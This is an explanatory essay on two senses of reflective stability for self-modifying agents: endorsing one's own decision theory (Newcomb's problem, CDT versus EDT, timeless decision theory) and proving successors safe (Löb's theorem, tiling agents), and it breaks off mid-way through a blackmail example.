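# Two senses of reflective stability: endorsing one's own decision theory and proving one's successors safe

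## Agents that can rewrite themselves, and two questions about them

Reflective stability is a property of agents that can change how they make decisions. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Theories of rational choice mostly treat an agent's way of choosing as fixed and address only what it should choose. But a program with access to its own source code could edit its decision procedure. Roughly, an agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its decision procedure after examining it.

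That rough description covers two different properties. Much of the literature comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, and especially from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In some of these texts, a stable agent is one that does not wish it had a different decision algorithm. In others, it is one that can establish, usually by formal proof, that whatever it builds or becomes will keep serving its goal. An agent can have either property without the other, and explaining why requires a little decision theory and logic.

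### Rewriting as building a successor

When a program replaces part of its own code, it decides what program will run next. It might as well write the new program on a second machine, start it, and switch itself off. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that such an agent's future self is one more part of its environment. They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and making sure that your own goals stay the same. "Successor" can therefore mean a separate machine, the agent after a rewrite, or the same agent after years of learning.

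*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) presents a formal model in which self-modification is part of every action. At each time step, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which policy (the rule that turns the history so far into a next action) it will use at the following step. An agent that leaves itself alone chooses its current policy again. Working out the value of an action requires following the chain of policies, because each later action is selected by the policy in force at that step. The model also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function (its scoring of outcomes) are independent of the modifications, so a modification is good or bad only because of what happens in the world afterwards.

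The two cases differ in practice. Someone who builds a separate agent has to give it goals, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that people cannot write down exactly what they want. A program that edits itself may be able to copy its goal into the new version unchanged.

### Expected value and Newcomb's problem

An agent needs a way to score actions or successors in order to compare them. The standard score is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability given the act. Decision theorists disagree about what "given the act" means.

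Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act using the probabilities one would assign to outcomes on learning that the act had occurred, so the best act is the one that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only how outcomes causally depend on the act and ignores merely evidential links, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. It recommends the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. The two theories usually agree.

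They disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being called the Predictor studies a player and then sets out two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor expects the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the player to take both. The Predictor then leaves, and the player may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

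| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Say the Predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever kind of player it faces. Then the averages are:

- One-boxers: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- Two-boxers: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

Other versions use a more reliable Predictor. The one in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout is 99% reliable, which widens the gap to an average of $990,000 for one-boxers against $11,000 for two-boxers. But the puzzle does not require a near-perfect Predictor, since with these payoffs one-boxers come out ahead on average whenever its accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

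An EDT agent does the sums above and takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that the opaque box is already full or empty and that its choice can't change which, so it uses the same probability, q, that the box is full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes both boxes. This is an instance of the dominance principle, under which an agent should choose an act that is better in every state of the world if the choice has no causal influence on the state.

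The CDT agent can know that players like itself usually find an empty box and still take both boxes. It reasons that each one-boxer who won $1,000,000 would have had $1,001,000 by taking both. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) reports the causal theorists' view that the Predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, much as an eccentric superintelligence might pay people to believe that the sky is green.

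Nor does EDT come out of the wider dispute unscathed. Yudkowsky gives a medical example in which people who chew gum die young of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. The reason is a gene that produces both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, against 99% of those who abstain; among non-carriers the figures are 8% and 11%. So gum protects everybody, and yet the news that someone has decided to chew it is bad news. The simple evidential rule tells people to avoid it, while CDT gets the answer most people think right. (Some defenders of EDT deny that their agent would abstain, through an argument known as the tickle defense, but its proponents believe that the same argument leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

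If a CDT agent can irrevocably resolve to take one box before the Predictor examines it, the resolution helps cause the prediction, so the agent's own causal reasoning favors making it. Yudkowsky notes that every decision theory agrees on this, even though a CDT agent would afterwards wish it could take the second box too. A program that can edit its code can make such a resolution by rewriting itself, though this is only one way to do it.

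### Proof, consistency and soundness

The other strand of the literature starts from agents that act on proofs. A formal theory consists of an exact language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. A short program can check a proof, even one that was very hard to find.

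A theory is consistent if it never proves both a formula and that formula's negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory is always consistent, because a formula and its negation can't both be true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, can be used to construct an example. Gödel showed that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" therefore gives a theory that is consistent but has a false axiom.

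An agent has reason to care whether the theory it uses for proofs is sound, because a proof is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) takes as a forerunner, is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once an internal search finds a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. If the theory is unsound, the program could rewrite itself based on a valid proof of a false claim.

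To take one action, an agent needs a proof about that action, but to hand over to a successor that will find its own proofs, it needs assurance about proofs that nobody has written yet. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the first agent must then affirm the correctness of any judgement the second might make, rather than accept only a particular one. The natural way to do that is to assert, for every formula, that if the successor's theory proves it, then it is true. Logicians call this set of statements the soundness schema for the theory. An agent that wants to assert the schema for its own theory runs into Löb's theorem (1955), which severely limits what a theory can prove about its own soundness.

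Weaver mentions that the first agent could avoid the difficulty by forbidding the second agent to act and using it only to look for proofs. The first agent can then check each proof in its own theory before doing anything, so it never has to trust the second agent's judgement. This gives up most of the benefit of delegation, since the first agent still has to approve every step.

### Two questions

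An agent with the power to rewrite itself can ask:

- "Would I rather have a different decision algorithm?"
- "Can I establish that my successor will act well when I cannot foresee its acts?"

An agent that answers no to the first question has *self-endorsement*. By its present standards, and over a stated class of problems, it prefers no other decision algorithm to its own. An agent that answers yes to the second has *successor trust*. It can establish that whatever its successor does will serve the agent's goal, without working out each action in advance.

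Self-endorsement concerns preference, and an agent may lack it even when it knows what any successor would do. The CDT agent waiting for the Predictor knows that a one-boxing successor will take one box, and it wants the change because it likes that predictable result. Self-endorsement also depends on the class of problems the agent faces. The same agent might have no objection to its algorithm in a world without predictors or anything like them.

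Successor trust concerns knowledge. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver travelling to an unfamiliar city, who plans the route beforehand but relies on a later self to manage the individual steps. They call this kind of reliance Vingean reflection, which means trusting a future self to apply its intelligence to one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. The problem is harder when the successor is cleverer than its builder, because a builder that could work out all the successor's moves in advance would have little need for it.

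Unlimited computing power would remove the problem of trusting a successor, but not the problem of endorsing one's own decision theory. Classical Bayesian decision theory assumes an agent that already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if such an agent knows its future self will be rational, it also knows which optimal policy that self will follow, so it has no unforeseen acts to worry about. A CDT agent would still wish to be a one-boxer, because extra computing doesn't make two-boxing pay better when a good Predictor is about to examine the player.

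Work on the second question continues. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) is about a base agent that tries to verify a proposed modification of itself. This problem is related to Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide, for every input program, whether that program has a given nontrivial behavioral property.

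### Being able to approve a copy, and approving nothing else

An agent might refuse to build another agent like itself because it would rather build something different, or because it cannot show that the copy would be safe. Even if it approves the copy, we can still ask what else it would approve.

The standard example compares satisficers, which accept any option whose expected value reaches some threshold, with maximizers, which accept only the best option. Yudkowsky observes in *Reflective stability* that a satisficer will approve the construction of another satisficer, but may also approve a maximizer, since it expects the maximizer's results to be good enough too. An agent that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips in the world, however, will in ordinary circumstances build only other paperclip maximizers. Yudkowsky calls an agent "reflectively consistent" if it can approve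 a similar successor, and "reflectively stable" if it meets the stronger condition of approving only similar successors.

Stuart Armstrong had argued for the satisficer's half of this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected value, while a satisficer with the same goal sometimes makes a worse one. So a maximizer's existence is worth at least as much as a satisficer's, leaving aside cases where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. A maximizing successor therefore clears the threshold whenever a satisficing one does.

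This shows less than the title suggests. A satisficer has no preference among options that are all good enough, so the inequality shows only that it *may* turn itself into a maximizer. One commenter asked why a satisficer already above its threshold wouldn't stay as it is. Another, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer that stays as it is falls short of its threshold. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, and she is about to go on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would turn down the 9 and get 10, for an expected total of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she can reach her threshold only by rewriting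 herself.

The example depends on how Sally is built. A satisficer that chose a whole strategy at the start and stuck to it could plan to refuse the 9, and would need no rewrite. Other commenters wanted to put the "good enough" into the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Both versions of Sally then score 8.5, so she gains nothing by switching. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer of a bounded utility, and that the remaining disagreement was linguistic. That seems right. An agent that accepts whatever meets a threshold can still approve of being the kind of agent it is without being committed to staying that way.

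Yudkowsky defines stability "in some regard", so an agent could insist that every successor share its goal but accept successors with a different decision rule. A stable agent also isn't necessarily a good one. A paperclip maximizer that never changes its goal is stable in that regard, even though its goal is bad for everyone who wants something other than paperclips.

### The words, by date

- **2010:** "Reflective consistency" appears in a section heading of Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, where it has to do with not wishing for a different decision algorithm. The heading before it has "dynamic consistency", the property of an agent whose later choices match what it would earlier have chosen for that moment.
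- **2013:** "Tiling" appears in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announces a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Tiling agents are agents whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents, with similar goals, in a repeating pattern.
- **2016:** "Tiling agents theory" is the title of a short reference entry last updated in January of that year. Yudkowsky, in *Tiling agents theory*, describes a theory of self-modifying agents that build successors very similar to themselves, and files it under Vingean reflection.

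## Not wishing for a different decision algorithm

In the 1950s, economists took up the question of whether people will later do what they now plan to do. Yudkowsky reached his 2010 definition of reflective consistency by extending this question from plans to whole decision algorithms, which introduced problem cases that the economists never had to face.

### Plans that a later self won't follow

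In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined someone dividing a fixed stock of consumption over a period of time. This person picks the plan that looks best today but is free to reconsider it on any later day. Strotz concluded that the person generally won't stick to the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens. The cause is discounting, which means giving less weight to a satisfaction the further off it is. Because the weights depend on distance from the present, they change as time passes.

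Suppose a woman gives full weight to today, 60% to tomorrow and 50% to the day after. On Monday she compares a treat worth 10 on Tuesday with a treat worth 13 on Wednesday. Tuesday's treat scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and Wednesday's scores 0.5 × 13 = 6.5, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday, that day's treat scores 10 and Wednesday's scores 0.6 × 13 = 7.8, so she takes Tuesday's. She learned nothing overnight, and her tastes changed only in that all the weights moved along by a day. Strotz showed that only a constant rate of discount (weights of 80%, 64%, 51.2% and so on), which he called the harmony case, rules out such reversals in general.

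According to Strotz, people outside the harmony case can precommit by removing a future option or attaching a penalty to it. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering toward them, and Strotz took his annual salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. People can also use consistent planning, which means rejecting any plan they expect to break and choosing the best of the rest.

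The philosopher Edward McClennen added a third possibility. A "sophisticated" chooser foresees what the later self will want and works around it, for example by precommitting. A "resolute" chooser adopts a plan and then carries it out, which uses fewer resources. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen calls the result of precommitment second best, because the devices use up scarce resources and bring choices only partly into line with the plan. He also doesn't think resolute people have to force themselves to follow the plan. In a note to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), he writes that a rational agent never acts against the preferences it has for actions at the time of choice. Those preferences can depend on the context, including what the agent resolved earlier.

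Yudkowsky agrees that being resolute is better than spending resources to bind oneself in advance. He adds that it is better still not to need resoluteness, because one's decision algorithm gives the same answer early and late. Such an agent is dynamically consistent.

An agent whose earlier and later preferences conflict can lose money to anyone who knows those preferences. Yudkowsky shows this with the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that many people make. They prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is equivalent to a 34% chance of playing the first. Suppose a hundred-sided die is rolled at noon, and the game continues only if it shows 34 or less. A switch, initially set to the certain $2,400, then decides which gamble from the first pair the player gets. Before noon, the player pays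 a penny to set the switch to the $2,500 gamble. If the game continues, the player pays another penny to set it back, and has then spent two cents to leave the switch where it started.

### Is the causal agent inconsistent?

A CDT agent that sees Newcomb's problem coming would pay to bind itself to one-boxing, which looks like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. A causal decision theorist can still deny that CDT is dynamically inconsistent, because people sometimes precommit even when they don't expect to change their minds.

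Yudkowsky borrows a game from McClennen to make the point. Row moves first and can be open or guarded. Column sees the move and then plays fair or exploits. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays fair | Column exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row is open | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row is guarded | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column gains by exploiting whatever Row does. Row knows this and stays guarded, so each player gets 2, although both would do better if Row were open and Column played fair. If Column can spend 0.2 on a device that forces it to play fair, and Row can see the device, Row will be open and Column ends up with 2.8. Column's preferences over outcomes never change, and it buys the device to influence Row. The causal theorist says that a CDT agent likewise always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and binds itself only to influence the Predictor.

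Yudkowsky answers by asking whether the timing of the decision changes what the agent receives. It may for Column, who has to do something that Row can see. But the Predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees last-minute decisions as well as it detects old resolutions, so someone who resolved last week to take one box gets the same as someone who decides to on the spot. Yudkowsky calls such a problem time-invariant, and he argues that paying to decide early in one is a sign of inconsistency. The causal theorist will object that an early resolution *causes* the million to be there, while a late decision is only correlated with it. Yudkowsky expects this objection and admits that his test assumes that outcomes are what matter.

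He then puts defenders of EDT in the same position with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. A clinical test assigns each participant one of two sodas at random. Chocolate Soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and Vanilla Soda produces one for vanilla. After drinking, the participant picks an ice cream. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda later gets $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Of past participants who chose chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk Chocolate Soda, and of those who chose vanilla, 90% had drunk Vanilla Soda.

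An EDT agent standing in front of the ice cream treats its own choice as news about the soda:

- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000.
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

It eats chocolate. Before the test, however, a binding promise to eat one flavor carries no news about which soda the experimenters will hand over, so the chance of Chocolate Soda is 50% either way:

- Promise to eat chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000.
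- Promise to eat vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000.

The EDT agent would rather bind itself to vanilla, and then, if nothing binds it, eats chocolate. (The desire has to be unconscious. An agent that could feel a craving for chocolate would already know which soda it had drunk, and its choice would tell it nothing more.)

The two theories fail in mirror-image cases, and their defenders have similar excuses. Evidentialists can say that early and late decisions differ in their value as news, and causalists can say that they differ in what they cause. Yudkowsky argues that the participant's payoff is the same in both cases, so anyone who rejects the first excuse in the soda case ought to reject the second in Newcomb's problem. It is fair to ask for equal treatment, but that doesn't settle whether to reject both excuses or accept both.

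### The definition

To get past this, Yudkowsky compares algorithms instead of decisions made at different times. In his 2010 sense, a decision algorithm is reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. She considers what would happen if she ran another algorithm and judges the results by her current rules and values.

A CDT agent that expects to meet the Predictor fits this definition. Before the Predictor examines it, the agent can either leave its code alone or add an exception that makes it take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. It evaluates both options by their causal consequences, as it does any action. If the Predictor is fully reliable, the agent gets $1,000 by leaving its code alone and $1,000,000 by adding the exception, so it prefers to add the exception.

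This argument uses no evidential reasoning. The agent might prefer some third algorithm to the patched one, but preferring any other algorithm to its own makes it reflectively inconsistent. If the agent first thinks about the problem when the boxes are already in front of it, however, it concludes that no rewrite can change their contents, and it takes both.

The same procedure shows that EDT is not reflectively stable in the soda case. Before drinking, the agent can compare leaving its code alone with adding an exception for vanilla, and the exception is worth $1,000 more.

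An agent that can't edit itself may still be reflectively inconsistent. A human two-boxer is, for example, if he looks ahead to Newcomb's problem and regrets not being a one-boxer. Predictably doing worse than other people isn't enough, because the agent must also wish for a different decision algorithm. In the chewing-gum case from *Timeless Decision Theory*, a carrier of the abscess gene who chews gum expects to do worse than the non-carriers who avoid it. She may well envy their genes, but chewing protects her, so she has no reason to want an algorithm that would make her stop.

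Yudkowsky argues that every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes that its future algorithm would choose differently. The converse does not hold. A causal theorist can deny that CDT involves a change of mind in Newcomb's problem and still have to grant that a CDT agent would prefer to run a different algorithm.

### Cases that break the simple criterion

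Reflective inconsistency does not always show that an algorithm is bad. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence shows a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000. It will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent chooses by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. Picking A to save the child does not work, because the superintelligence reads the parent's thoughts and objects to any weighing of consequences.

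A human parent might have no way to save her daughter, but an AI parent could do it with a small edit to her own code. The new code maximizes expected utility except between 7 and 8 a.m. on July 3, 2109, when it picks the alphabetically first of two labeled boxes without calculating. Any expected-utility maximizer that loved its daughter enough would want this edit, so the maximizer is reflectively inconsistent in this situation. This doesn't count against maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky says he would think less of an algorithm that refused to change in such a desperate situation.

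Bad algorithms can also meet the criterion. Isaac Asimov said he would take only the clear box in Newcomb's problem, which led Yudkowsky to imagine a causal agent so proud of its rationality that no sum of money could make up for losing that rationality. Such an agent doesn't wish for a different algorithm, but only because it places enormous value on the one it has, so Yudkowsky calls it reflectively consistent "only trivially". When he asks what an agent would prefer, he means an agent that cares about what happens to it and has no separate attachment to a way of thinking.

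That condition still allows some trivial cases, such as an agent that always takes the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky observes in a footnote that this agent would do well to choose another philosophy, but that no decision theory comes before "alphabetical". The agent therefore endorses its own theory, even though it is hopeless at getting what anybody might want. Its endorsement also depends only on what the theories are called, since it would switch to a rival named "aardvark theory".

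A less broken agent can sometimes notice its own fault. Yudkowsky's Abby reasons normally except when she has exactly four options, in which case she takes the first in alphabetical order. Offered a fifty percent chance of $1,000, a ninety percent chance of $10,000, a ten percent chance of $10 and an eight percent chance of $100, she takes the last because "eight" comes first alphabetically. If she compares her present algorithm with a repaired one, she has only two options, so the bug isn't triggered and she picks the repaired one. If she considers four candidate algorithms, the bug can determine her choice again. Whether an agent endorses its own algorithm may depend on which alternatives it considers and how many there are.

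### Decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky deals with the Alphabetical Box by restricting the class of problems. A problem is decision-determined if the payoff depends on nothing about the agent except the type of choice it makes in decisions it actually faces at some point in the problem. Chance is allowed, so a Predictor that is right 90% of the time is acceptable, but the payoff may not depend on the agent's name, genes or algorithm. The Alphabetical Box is excluded because two parents who both take box A for different reasons receive different payoffs. Newcomb's problem qualifies because its payoff depends only on the player's type of choice, which matters once when the Predictor fills the opaque box and again when the player takes one box or two.

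Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem doesn't qualify, because its payoff depends on how the player decides. The Predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to decide by flipping a coin. Yudkowsky drops this condition.

The definition is about mechanisms, so it isn't enough that everyone who made the same choice in the past got the same result. Yudkowsky imagines a vaccine A that makes everybody sick for a week, and a vaccine B that makes people of one genotype sick for a month and people of a second genotype sick for a day. If everyone who has ever taken B happened to have the first genotype, the problem looks decision-determined, because B has always led to a month of sickness. But someone who knows she has the second genotype would be foolish to take A, since B would make her sick for only a day.

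Some decision-determined problems are also *action-determined*, meaning that the mechanism refers only to actions the agent has already taken. No algorithm can outperform a CDT agent on these problems, and the CDT agent has no wish to change its algorithm or to precommit. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the Predictor responds to a choice the player hasn't made yet.

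Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria to show that self-endorsement is possible over the whole wider class. Gloria knows how the problem works. For each type of choice, she calculates the expected payoff of agents who choose that way, then makes the choice with the highest payoff. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers have the higher average payoff, so she takes one box. In the soda case, she eats vanilla.

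Gloria has no reason to want another algorithm. In a decision-determined problem, the table that links types of choice to expected payoffs is the same for every agent. Any rival algorithm also leads to some type of choice, so it gets a payoff from that table, and Gloria already gets the largest one. This result follows almost directly from how Yudkowsky defines Gloria and the class of decision-determined problems, but it shows that an agent can be dynamically and reflectively consistent over that class without any special fondness for its own algorithm.

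Gloria never needs to precommit. A CDT agent that sees a Newcomb's problem coming and can bind itself does just as well as she does, but it does worse when the problem arrives without warning. It then thinks it is too late to affect what is in the opaque box, so it takes both boxes. Gloria takes only the opaque box, which contains the million because the Predictor could foresee her choice.

EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends eating vanilla, so choosing both may look odd. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, one after first saying chocolate. The three one-boxers' choices fit neither theory, though Yudkowsky concedes that four friends are a small sample.

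Gloria needs full knowledge of the problem's mechanism, and her guarantee covers only problems in the class. Yudkowsky's own proposal, timeless decision theory (TDT), is meant to handle the general case and to agree with Gloria where she applies. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation occurs. In his blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he claimed reflective consistency for TDT only on problems where the payoff depends on the type of decision but not otherwise on the algorithm. A commenter on the post offered a counterexample in which an agent must submit a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The other programs run TDT, can't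 modify themselves and have read the submitted code, but none of them knows which opponent it will face.

If the agent submits a CDT program, each TDT program calculates a 50% chance of meeting another TDT program, which will make the same choice it does, and a 50% chance of meeting the CDT program, which will defect. Cooperating is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 and defecting is worth 1, so the TDT program cooperates. The CDT program defects and gets 6, while a TDT program in its place would cooperate and get only 5. A TDT agent playing the game itself would therefore want to rewrite itself into something that defects.

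Yudkowsky replied that this falls outside the class. The other programs respond to how one's decision depends on theirs, so different algorithms face different payoff tables. The reply is correct by his definition, but the result depends heavily on that definition. TDT endorses itself over the stated problems and stops doing so once other agents inspect code and react to what they find.

### "Why ain't you rich?"

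One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. In a 1978 passage that Yudkowsky quotes, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the causal theorists' usual answer, that the Predictor rewards irrationality. On this view, Newcomb's problem is rigged against rational agents, much as the Alphabetical Box is.

Yudkowsky agrees that a Predictor could be rigged in this way. For example, it could leave the opaque box empty for followers of some one-boxing theory Q, whatever they would choose. Being a Q-follower would then be bad luck, and everyone, including Q-followers, would take both boxes because the opaque box's contents wouldn't depend on their choice. The Predictor in Newcomb's problem instead pays anyone who takes one box, whether they decided by careful calculation or by choosing alphabetically. Gibbard and Harper can describe this as a reward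 for irrationality only if they have already decided that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. I think their answer fails as a complaint about fairness for anyone who accepts that a fair problem may depend on what one is going to choose.

A causal theorist may refuse to accept that, and hold that only action-determined problems are fair. Yudkowsky responds with a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man stranded in the desert promises to pay a passing driver once they reach his home. In Yudkowsky's version, the driver is entirely selfish and the rescue costs $20 in food and gas, so the driver will make it only if the man will pay $100 afterwards. If the man is a CDT agent who cares only about his own money, he will have no reason to pay once he is home. A driver who can read this in his face will leave him in the desert. The driver isn't trying to reward irrationality and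 just wants a passenger who will pay.

The example makes dependence on future choices look ordinary, but it fits the theory less neatly than Newcomb's problem does. Some people blush more easily than others, and some wrongly believe they will pay, so a real driver responds to more than the passenger's eventual choice. Yudkowsky admits this and calls the case "decision-contaminated". Gloria is relevant to it only if the driver is an ideal predictor.

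Gibbard and Harper's second argument uses a version of the game in which players see what is in the first box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Of a million subjects, 1% find $1,000,000, and of those 10,000 people only 100 take the extra $1,000. The others explain that if they were the sort of person who took it, they wouldn't be millionaires. Gibbard and Harper find it absurd to turn down the $1,000 once the million is certain, and conclude that the "why ain't you rich" argument must be faulty because it recommends turning it down.

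Yudkowsky accepts the recommendation, because any agent that could rewrite itself before the game would become one that leaves the $1,000. He objects that Gibbard and Harper judge a rival algorithm by whether its individual choices look sensible under their present theory, a test under which nobody could ever change theories. This is a strong objection to treating a feeling of absurdity as decisive. It is less helpful to someone who is looking at the million and wants to know what leaving the $1,000 will achieve, because reflective consistency concerns which algorithm to have beforehand.

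James Joyce's 1999 defense of CDT relies on that gap. His two-boxer, Rachel, admits to the one-boxer Irene that she wishes she were the type who refuses the $1,000, because that would have made her rich. But she is wishing for the options Irene had, which doesn't commit her to approving of Irene's choice. Rachel took the $1,000 because it was the most she could get, given the type she is.

Yudkowsky replies that Rachel's wish is peculiar because it is about her own decision. She wants only to be someone who takes one box, for whatever reason, not to have Irene's genes or upbringing. The gum-chewer who envies a non-carrier, by contrast, wants something that her decision could never give her. So everyone involved, including Joyce, agrees that Rachel is reflectively inconsistent on a decision-determined problem.

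Other philosophers start from the same fact as Joyce and reach the opposite conclusion. According to McClennen, David Gauthier argues that a cooperative disposition benefits people by bringing them opportunities, and concludes that acting on the disposition is rational too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* shows how far this leads with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay $1,000,000 tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. By the afternoon the money has either been paid or not, so drinking gains nothing. Gauthier and McClennen hold that someone who did well to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink. Many people find that completely counterintuitive and count it against the theory.

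Joyce's argument blocks the step from "Rachel wishes she were a one-boxer" to "Rachel chose wrongly". One can rank types of agent before the prediction and acts after it, and the two rankings can disagree without contradiction. But the argument doesn't refute Yudkowsky's factual claim that a CDT agent that cares only about outcomes, and sees such a problem coming, will want to replace its algorithm. Showing that CDT is irrational would take a further premise, that a rational algorithm doesn't recommend its own replacement on decision-determined problems, and Joyce has no reason to grant it. Yudkowsky concedes that he cannot claim to have shown CDT to be "irrational". The factual claim still matters to someone building a program that can edit itself, whatever "rational" means, because the program may not keep the algorithm it started with.

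The claim rests on particular worked cases. Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that he had never seen a formal framework for computing the relative expected utility of different decision algorithms, and that without one the arguments about reflective inconsistency would stay less formal than those about dynamic inconsistency. The cases use ordinary arithmetic with probabilities and payoffs. The CDT agent considering its patch doesn't have to prove anything about the patched program, because the patch specifies the program's choice in Newcomb's problem. Gloria needs only her table of choices and payoffs, and Yudkowsky writes that she could be a short computer program that reads the problem from a small file.

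## What self-endorsement does and does not show

A CDT agent that foresees Newcomb's problem wants a different algorithm, and it can switch to one if it can edit its own code. So a programmer might start with CDT and let the agent rewrite itself until it no longer wants to change, hoping the result is a good decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that this shortcut fails because the agent would stop at the wrong algorithm.

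### The successor that CDT would build

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Events happen in this order:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. A machine copies the agent.
3. Each of the two resulting agents has a chance to rewrite itself.
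4. The two agents play the prisoner's dilemma.

At step 1, the CDT agent can see that if it leaves its code alone, both players will run CDT and defect, and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will have the new code too, so both will cooperate and it will get 2. CDT therefore prescribes the rewrite. This is ordinary causal reasoning, because a change made before the copying affects both players.

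Now suppose the agent misses that chance. At step 3 the other player already exists, and the agent can't change it by rewriting its own code. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. The agent's expected payoff is 2p if it rewrites itself to cooperate and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 if it keeps CDT, so CDT prescribes no rewrite at step 3 and defection at step 4. Both players reason this way, so both defect and get 1.

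The rewrite at step 1 also has to cover later rewrites. If it only added an instruction to cooperate and left CDT to decide later changes to the agent's code, then at step 3 CDT would recommend deleting the instruction to try to get 3 from a cooperating copy.

The agent wants the same things throughout, but its choice at step 3 has fewer effects than its choice at step 1. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent at time t will want to prevent this drift, so it will turn itself into an agent that always does what would have been best given what its choices could causally affect at t. This successor does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t but as badly as CDT in those that began earlier.

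The successor is nicknamed "son of CDT". The online encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT*, on Arbital, applies the idea to Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if the Predictor examines the successor itself, but takes both if the Predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out from it what the successor would be like. Any agents that the successor builds will use the same cut-off date.

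A blackmail case shows what this can cost. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can predict perfectly what an agent with that code will do. He also has a virus that would cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system paid him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself to refuse payment.

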